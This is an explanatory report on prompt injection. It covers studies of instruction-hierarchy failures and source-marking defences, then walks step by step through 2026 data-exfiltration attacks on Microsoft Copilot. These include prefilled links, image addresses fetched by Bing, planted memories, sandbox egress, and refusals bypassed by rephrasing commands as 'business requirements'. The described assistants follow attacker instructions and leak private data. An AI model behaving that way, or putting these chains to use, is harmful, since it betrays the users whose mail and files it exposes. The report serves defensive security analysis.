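Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, examined models' written reasoning to find where failures occur. They divided the task into finding the relevant instructions, deciding which one takes priority, and producing an answer that follows that decision. In one example, the system prompt contained an access code and an instruction never to reveal it. The user then asked for the system prompt as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. The model wrote in its reasoning that the code must not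 appear but included it in the answer, so the failure came in the last step.

This happened more often with some models and tasks than with others. When instructions concerned safety, Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures were mostly of this last kind, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B more often prioritized the wrong instruction. When instructions concerned the form of the answer, models were more likely to miss the system instruction in longer conversations.

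Another experiment gave the clearest evidence that a model can identify a conflict between instructions without acting on it. The system prompt told Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open Google model, to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. The model followed the system prompt 61.7% of the time when there was one harmless exchange in between, but never when there were eight. Yet it almost always answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly whether the request broke a rule.

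Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build a defence in which a second run of the model checks the input for conflicts or reviews the draft answer. The best version cut GPT-5.3's failures by 86% against fixed attacks but only 45% against adaptive ones. These results suggest that asking the model to look for conflicts helps, but attackers can still influence the check.

There are two reasons to be cautious about using these results against the role-confusion account. First, as Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge, written reasoning is an imperfect record of what happens inside a model. Second, most of their conflicts were between a genuine system prompt and a genuine user message, in which no text imitated the style of a more trusted role. A model could identify the source correctly in those cases and still misjudge a planted email.

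Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, examined the activations instead. They gave eight models 41 kinds of conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt requiring a structured data format and a user request for prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of the conflicts. A probe reading its activations just before it answered predicted with 97% accuracy which instruction it would follow. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the researchers' wording of it reached 80%.

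The probe predicted which instruction would win, not which one came from the system, so this result does not show that the model represented the source. A model that is about to answer in prose must have some internal sign of it. The steering results are more informative. Balp-Straffon and colleagues raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% across four kinds of conflict by adding a suitable direction to the activations. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes reached only 16%. A direction can therefore predict behaviour very well and do little to change it, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from Mogford's failed attempt.

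Their behavioural results also qualify the idea that tags hardly matter. To isolate the effect of the system tag, they compared each conflict with a version that put both instructions in the user's message. The system tag raised compliance by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B and by 20 points in gpt-oss-20b, the main model in the role-confusion experiments. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered compliance by 29 points. Developers can evidently train a model to give a tag considerable weight, at least when the text under it doesn't imitate another role.

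Zeng's *Who is In Charge?* (2025) had already found that signs of a conflict appear in a model's early layers. The signs were stronger when a system prompt and a user disagreed than when the conflict came from a social cue, such as a claim that most people agree. But the model consistently resolved only the social conflicts, by following the cue. Detecting a conflict and obeying the right instruction were separate abilities in that study too.

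Both kinds of failure probably occur. Role confusion better explains cases where an attacker imitates a trusted role, since changing only the style greatly changed the result. It doesn't explain why a model would state the correct rule in its reasoning and then break it.

### Marking the source of every token

If models rely too much on style, developers could give them a clearer signal of where text came from. An ordinary role tag appears only at the beginning and end of a passage, perhaps thousands of tokens away from a planted sentence. ASIDE, the 2025 method that rotates the embeddings of data, marks every token instead. Other researchers have added a separate list of numbers for each source:

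input for a token = token embedding + source embedding

In this design, the model would receive a different input for the word "send" when Dana types it than when it comes from the supplier's email. Some versions add the source embedding again in later layers so that the signal does not fade.

As with ASIDE, the model still has to learn to use the mark. In ordinary training conversations, the source embedding would match the style, as the tag does, so the model could keep relying on style. Developers would also need to train the model on examples where the two conflict, such as user-style commands in tool output, and reward it for following the source. Ye suspects that models learn much of their sense of roles from the huge collections of text used in earlier training, which would make their reliance on style harder to change later. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language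 Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes the challenge as making source labels "semantically effective rather than merely decorative".

Another approach changes attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it handles a new one. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports that learned gates on attention make models more robust to injection. In principle, a gate could let the model read the delivery date in a supplier's email while limiting the email's influence on what the model does. This is difficult because attention carries both the email's meaning and its influence on the answer.

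*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that some such change is necessary. It argues that a model can never prevent every injection if it uses the same embeddings for instructions and data and has no enforced separation between them. Part of the argument is that finite training cannot cover the unlimited ways to phrase the same command. Even if the proof is sound, it rules out only perfect prevention, and a large reduction in successful attacks could still be worth having. It also doesn't predict how often attacks on a particular company's assistant will succeed.

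Marking tokens by source does not solve the problem of copied instructions either, because the application would normally mark the whole summary as the assistant's own work. Giving the summary the email's lower status, as FIDES does with its labels, would avoid this, but the model would then also have to treat its own correct statement of the delivery date as a stranger's text.

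## 2026: New leaks after each repair, and why they were hard to foresee

Security companies kept finding new ways to get private data out of Microsoft's assistants in 2026. Varonis, a data security company, published three attacks, named Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch. In December, Cato AI Labs published three more under the name ReLeak. This team found EchoLeak when it was called Aim Labs, and changed its name after Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaws behind all six attacks before the researchers published the details.

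| Name and publication | Product | Reported and repaired | Clicks needed | How the data left | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt, January | Consumer Copilot | Repaired by January 2026 | One | In messages between Copilot and the attacker's server | None reported |
| SearchLeak, 15 June | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Repaired in June 2026 | One | In an image address that Bing fetched | None, according to Microsoft |
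| CoSnitch, August | Consumer Copilot | Reported in December 2025, repaired by August 2026 | One | In requests that Copilot made to the attacker's server | None reported |
| ReLeak, 3 December | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Reported 29 July to 20 August, repaired 17 September, 11 November and 15 November | None | In an image address, in a link inside a new file, or through code that Copilot ran | None known to Cato |

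### Links that ask the question for the user

The Reprompt attack began with a genuine link to Microsoft's Copilot site. When the victim clicked it, Copilot opened with a request the attacker had written and carried it out as if the victim had typed it. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), the attacker's server then sent Copilot further requests, each based on the previous answer. Copilot's protection against leaks covered only the first request. Varonis's own account, which the Cloud Security Alliance republished, describes the data leaking from Copilot little by little. Inspecting the link would have revealed almost nothing about what the attacker meant to take.

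The January leak did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot customers, so a company could reasonably have concluded that the business version was safer. Five months later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reported that the same method of entry worked in Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches a company's mail, meetings and files. The researchers said this surprised them because the business version was supposed to have additional safeguards.

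CoSnitch used a prefilled link too. Varonis' *CoSnitch* explains that the request finished even if the victim closed the tab straight away. At first the attacker could get only what the victim had told Copilot in earlier sessions, but could get more if the victim had connected Copilot to other services, such as Gmail or an online calendar. The researchers learned how to get past some of the safeguards by asking Copilot why it had refused their requests.

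CoSnitch also included a flaw in Copilot's memory. If the victim asked Copilot to summarise a malicious web page, the page could plant an instruction among the saved memories. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the instruction remained even after the victim changed their password, ended all open sessions and re-registered their device. These are the usual remedies after a break-in. They work by shutting out an intruder, so they didn't remove an instruction that was stored in the victim's own account and that Copilot itself was following.

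As with the "Summarize with AI" buttons, the assistant receives the attacker's text with the user's privileges, so a filter that looks for instructions in retrieved emails and documents would not necessarily check it.

### SearchLeak: ordinary features in a row

Suppose Dana receives a message with a link to a Microsoft page. Her company's link filter lets it through because the address belongs to Microsoft. She clicks, and Copilot's search opens with the attacker's request already entered. Copilot searches her mailbox and writes the subject line of an email, which might contain a login code, into the address of an image in its answer. Her browser requests the image from Bing, which contacts the attacker's server to fetch it. The table shows the normal purpose of each part of the product and what it did in this attack.

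| Part of the product | Normal purpose | Role in the leak |
|---|---|---|
| A link that opens a search with the question filled in | Saves typing | Made the attacker's words look like Dana's request |
| Search across mail, calendar and files | Finds anything Dana may open | Supplied the private data |
| Display of the answer while the model is still writing | Saves waiting | Let the browser request the image early |
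| Permission to load images from Bing | Lets the page use Microsoft's own search engine | Got the request past the browser's list of permitted servers |
| Bing's ability to fetch an image from a given address | Analyses pictures for the user | Carried the data to the attacker |

Microsoft had a safeguard against images in answers. It turned the formatting into plain text that a browser would not act on, but it ran only once the answer was complete, after the browser had already sent its request. This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two events happens first.

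Varonis counts three of these parts as weaknesses: the prefilled request, the late safeguard and Bing's fetching of outside addresses. Web engineers have known about the last two types of weakness for many years. Varonis thinks the prefilled request made them worth exploiting, because it let an attacker control what Copilot wrote. If any one of the three had been missing, the data would not have leaked.

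This makes each flaw easy to underrate on its own. A page that briefly displays an image does little harm if the image can come only from Microsoft's servers. Varonis writes that each weakness by itself "might seem manageable", much as Rehberger's invisible characters seemed to Microsoft in 2024.

The chain needed every link, so Microsoft could break it by repairing any one of them. Varonis does not say which links Microsoft repaired. Attackers could still use any unrepaired link in another chain.

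### How severe SearchLeak was

Accounts of SearchLeak's severity differ. Varonis reports that Microsoft gave it a maximum severity rating of critical, and SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails* repeats this. TechRadar reports a rating of 10 out of 10.

The two descriptions belong to different scales. Microsoft rates flaws in words, from low through moderate and important to critical. A number out of 10 normally comes from the formula that gave EchoLeak its 9.3. In version 3.1 of that formula, a flaw that requires the victim to click cannot score 10. The click reduces the component for ease of exploitation from 3.9 to about 2.8, so even an attack that did the greatest possible damage of every kind would get

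1.08 × (2.84 + 6.05) ≈ 9.6

TechRadar may have turned the words "maximum severity" into a number. For an attack that needs a click and only reveals confidential data, the formula gives 6.5, or 7.4 if the damage extends beyond the component with the flaw. If no click were needed, the second figure would be 8.6, which is also the score Microsoft gave one of the ReLeak flaws.

These scores are calculated from the published formula and were not assigned to SearchLeak by Microsoft. They show that a flaw can merit a "critical" rating and still get a middling number. Security.NL's *Kritieke lekken in Exchange Online en Copilot maakten datadiefstal mogelijk*, a Dutch news report, points out that flaws which only reveal information aren't usually rated critical, but that Microsoft made an exception here. That seems justified, since a stolen login code can open other accounts. According to The Next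 Web, such codes often remain valid for several minutes, which is long enough for an attacker to use one. A security team that sorts its work by number alone might have put SearchLeak well down the list, although it had nothing to install because Microsoft made the repair on its own servers.

### ReLeak: three more ways out

ReLeak brought back the zero-click attack. Cato's own report, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), describes three separate chains, each starting with an email. As with EchoLeak, the attack takes effect once Dana asks Copilot something that leads it to process the message. Copilot then follows the planted instructions, collects information that Dana is allowed to see and sends it out. Microsoft's filter for indirect injection stopped none of the three chains.

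One attack chain sent the data out in the address of an image. Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* report that Bing fetched the image, as in SearchLeak, but *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) names Teams. In either case, a Microsoft service contacted the attacker's server. Microsoft had repaired SearchLeak in June, before Cato sent its first report on 29 July. If Bing fetched the image, the June repair would have closed one route through Bing and left another open.

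In another chain, Copilot created a document with the private data written into a link and saved it to the company's OneDrive or SharePoint storage. Microsoft's background processes then visited the link, perhaps to prepare a preview or check it for malicious content. The researchers got this to work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*, a Russian news report, says the visit came one to eight minutes after the conversation ended and that the user never opened the file. Pravda.ru is a weak source for such a precise figure, but Punto Informatico also reports that data could leave after the chat was over.

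In the remaining chain, Copilot ran code in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. The code sent data straight to an outside server, although Microsoft's documentation stated that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic.

Each chain worked without the others, so after Microsoft repaired the sandbox on 17 September, attackers could still use the image and the file to leak data until November. Judging by the dates of the reports, Microsoft took between 28 and 50 days to fix the sandbox and between 83 and 109 days to fix each of the other two. These repairs were faster than EchoLeak's, which took five months, but Cato still complained that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

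Cato had used AI agents to write malicious prompts and test them on Copilot. It is unclear how much time the agents saved compared with the three months of work behind EchoLeak. But agents can try many more variations than a person can, and criminals can use them too.

### Tests that would have been reassuring

A company that tested Copilot carefully before these disclosures could still have concluded it was safe, because each attack worked under conditions that an ordinary test would not cover.

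Copilot would probably refuse an email that bluntly told it to collect private data. But according to Fadilpašić, Cato found that Copilot refused a command and then accepted it when the researchers presented it as a "business requirement". Work email is full of requirements about what a report must contain or which reference a reply must quote, and an assistant that ignored them all would do its job badly. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) reports that Måløy had found something similar in Word, where he presented his hidden instructions as rules for tracking sources and keeping the text readable.

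The winning emails in Microsoft's contest and the experiments on role confusion had both suggested that an assistant might refuse a command phrased one way and follow it when phrased another. A refusal in a test is therefore poor evidence that Copilot won't take the same action when the command is reworded.

The tester might next check Copilot's answers for suspicious images or links. With SearchLeak, the safeguard would have turned the image into plain text by the time the answer was finished, so an automatic test of the final text would have passed. The tester could have seen the failure only by watching what the browser requested while the answer was still appearing.

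A company can also monitor the traffic that leaves its network. It would have seen Dana's browser contact Bing, which is routine in most offices. The request to the attacker's server came from Bing's computers, which the company can't monitor. In the ReLeak chain that used a file, Dana's computer made no suspicious request. Security staff usually trust large, familiar services more than unknown ones, and in these cases the data left through a familiar service.

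A tester who saw no leak during the conversation and closed the window would also have missed data that left minutes later. It would be hard to trace the outgoing request back to the email and the question afterwards, because the email might have arrived days earlier, Dana's question would look innocent, and a background process would have made the request after she had moved on.

Testing an assistant in one program doesn't reliably show how it will behave in another. The security company Permiso found that the same planted email affected Copilot differently in Outlook and in Teams. This is plausible because, even with the same model, each program can put different material into the context, apply different checks and display answers differently.

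Permiso's tests also drew attention to planted warnings in summaries. Dana might ignore a security warning in a stranger's email, but she is more likely to trust it if Copilot repeats it in a summary, because it then looks like advice from her company's own assistant. This can do damage even if Copilot leaks no private data, because Dana may act on the warning and hand over a password herself.

### Counting the combinations

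Some arithmetic shows why testing every case soon becomes impractical. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant reads 10 kinds of source, such as emails, chats and web pages. It handles the text in 5 processing steps, such as retrieval and summarising, and its output can take effect along 8 paths, such as a displayed answer or a saved file. A planted instruction could then follow

10 × 5 × 8 = 400

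combinations, before anyone considers its wording. With 20 phrasings of each, a tester would need 8,000 trials, and because a model's answers vary, more than one trial of each.

Every new feature adds to the total. A ninth output path would add 10 × 5, or 50, combinations. Closing one of the eight existing paths would remove 50 and leave 350. Blocking one phrasing, as Microsoft first did with Måløy's document, removes very few of the 8,000.

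The total also grows when an answer can become a source. Suppose that 2 of the 8 paths, a saved file and a saved memory, lead back into a later context. There are then 10 × 5 × 2 = 100 ways for an instruction to come back, and each can continue through any of the 5 steps and 8 paths:

100 × 5 × 8 = 4,000

An attacker needs only one combination that works. If each of the original 400 combinations had a 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and these chances were independent, the chance of at least one flaw would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. In a real product they wouldn't be independent, since one fault can affect many combinations. Flaws therefore come in clusters, but a single good repair can fix a whole cluster.

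This last point is the best answer to the argument from numbers. If a vendor can make each of the 8 output paths safe whatever text reaches it, it needs only 8 checks instead of having to examine 400 combinations. This is why designs that restrict what an assistant can do after reading untrusted text are attractive.

This works only if the list of paths is complete. Microsoft had blocked external images, restricted which servers the browser could contact and isolated the sandbox. But in the ReLeak chain that used a file, the data left through background processes that had no obvious connection to displaying an answer. An engineer listing everything Copilot does might not have thought to include them. If one path were missing, 50 of the combinations would go unchecked, even though the list looked complete.

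### The lethal trifecta

The strongest reason to think these leaks were foreseeable is Willison's lethal trifecta, the rule that a system can be made to leak if it has private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. In June 2025, Willison wrote in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the same problem would arise any time the three came together.

Willison's rule held over the next 18 months, and all four disclosures in 2026 fit it. The private data was in mailboxes, files, calendars or past conversations, and the attacker's text came in through a link, a web page or an email. Each attack also had a way to send the data out, though the method varied. Willison could expect more leaks of this kind without knowing anything about Bing or the order in which Microsoft ran its safeguards.

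Almost every useful enterprise assistant has the first two elements, so buyers can't use the rule to predict which product will leak next, or when. It also gives them little help in choosing between products.

The third condition of Willison's rule is also harder to check than it looks. Before ReLeak, Microsoft's documentation stated that the sandbox had no way out, so a reader could have accepted the rule completely and still expected no leak from there. The rule gives the right forecast only if one also assumes that a complex product probably has ways out that its makers haven't found. That assumption had plenty of support after EchoLeak, the diagrams of August 2025 and SearchLeak, but in 2023 it would have seemed pessimistic.

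The rule also covers only theft, so it would not have prepared anyone for the altered figures in Måløy's reports, a planted warning in a summary or the emoji request of 2024.

### What Microsoft could have known

The exact chains were hard to predict, but several of their parts were public before they were reused. Tenable had reported prefilled links in ChatGPT to OpenAI in April 2025. By January 2026 Microsoft knew that such links worked in consumer Copilot, since it had repaired Reprompt, so it had good reason to check whether its business search page accepted them too. Perhaps it did and judged the other safeguards sufficient. That decision would have been defensible if the weakness were considered alone, but it would have underestimated the risk of the whole chain.

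When Varonis published SearchLeak, it recommended reviewing every permitted server that fetches user-supplied addresses, because an attacker could use any of them to send data out. That came close to describing the next attack, ReLeak. If Bing did fetch the image in ReLeak, a complete review would have found that route. However, Microsoft had about six weeks between the publication of SearchLeak and Cato's first report, and reviewing all its services might well take longer.

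Only Microsoft could also fully list its own background processes and what they do with links. Researchers had to discover these one at a time by experiment. But Microsoft had no better chance than anyone else of predicting the wording of future injections, which an attacker would find by trying thousands of phrases.

Better models have not removed the need for such a list. Microsoft's second response to Måløy was to move Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5, but he reported that modified instructions worked on GPT-5.6 the next day. He argued that blocking particular phrasings does not address the cause. SoylentNews makes the same criticism of the whole industry, describing its safeguards as ad hoc attempts to contain the consequences of a gullibility that nobody can fix.

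That criticism is somewhat unfair to safeguards that control where data can go. They do limit the damage from an attack, as they are meant to, and each repair has forced researchers to find a different route. The weakness is in applying them to one feature at a time.

### What a customer could have known

Customers had much less information. Microsoft's notice about SearchLeak appeared a few days before Varonis published, and according to Security.NL it mentioned only the mishandling of "special elements", for example in commands. Security.NL's *Microsoft dicht kritieke Copilot-lekken die datadiefstal mogelijk maken* describes equally brief notices about three other critical flaws, two in Microsoft 365 Copilot and one in Copilot Chat in the Edge browser. A careful reader of these notices would have known that Copilot kept having serious leaks, but not what the leaks had in common.

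Even this record was incomplete, so a customer who judged the product by counting official entries would have undercounted its flaws. When Cato published in December, only one of the three ReLeak flaws had a public entry in the official databases, and The Hacker News found none for Måløy's attack on Word.

Secrecy before a repair protects customers, because publishing a working attack would help criminals more than it would help most companies. But it also means that customers' information is always out of date. Måløy reported his attack on 6 March 2026, and it still worked on 28 July. Cato sent its first report on 29 July, and Microsoft finished the last ReLeak repair on 15 November. For almost all of the 254 days between Måløy's report and that repair, Microsoft knew of at least one unrepaired attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its customers did not know of any until the end of July.

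The absence of known victims does not settle how much this mattered. Microsoft found no misuse of SearchLeak. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, also mentions no active exploitation. Cato knew of no affected customers. Microsoft can search its own records, so its statement carries some weight. But the attacks were designed to leave few traces with the victim, and a company whose data left through Bing would have had no records of its own to search.

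Varonis's recommendations also show how little a customer could do directly. A company can follow its advice to watch for suspicious Copilot search links. Varonis also advised security teams to review the list of permitted servers and to make answers safe before displaying them, but only Microsoft can change either of these in Copilot. Companies that build their own assistants can follow all three recommendations.

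A customer could still have planned for a leak without knowing how it would happen, by limiting the files each employee, and therefore an attacker, could reach. Suppose Dana needs 2,000 files for her work, but careless sharing has given her access to 50,000 more. Removing that extra access would cut the number of files exposed through her account by about 96%, whether the data left through an image, a new file or a route nobody had discovered.
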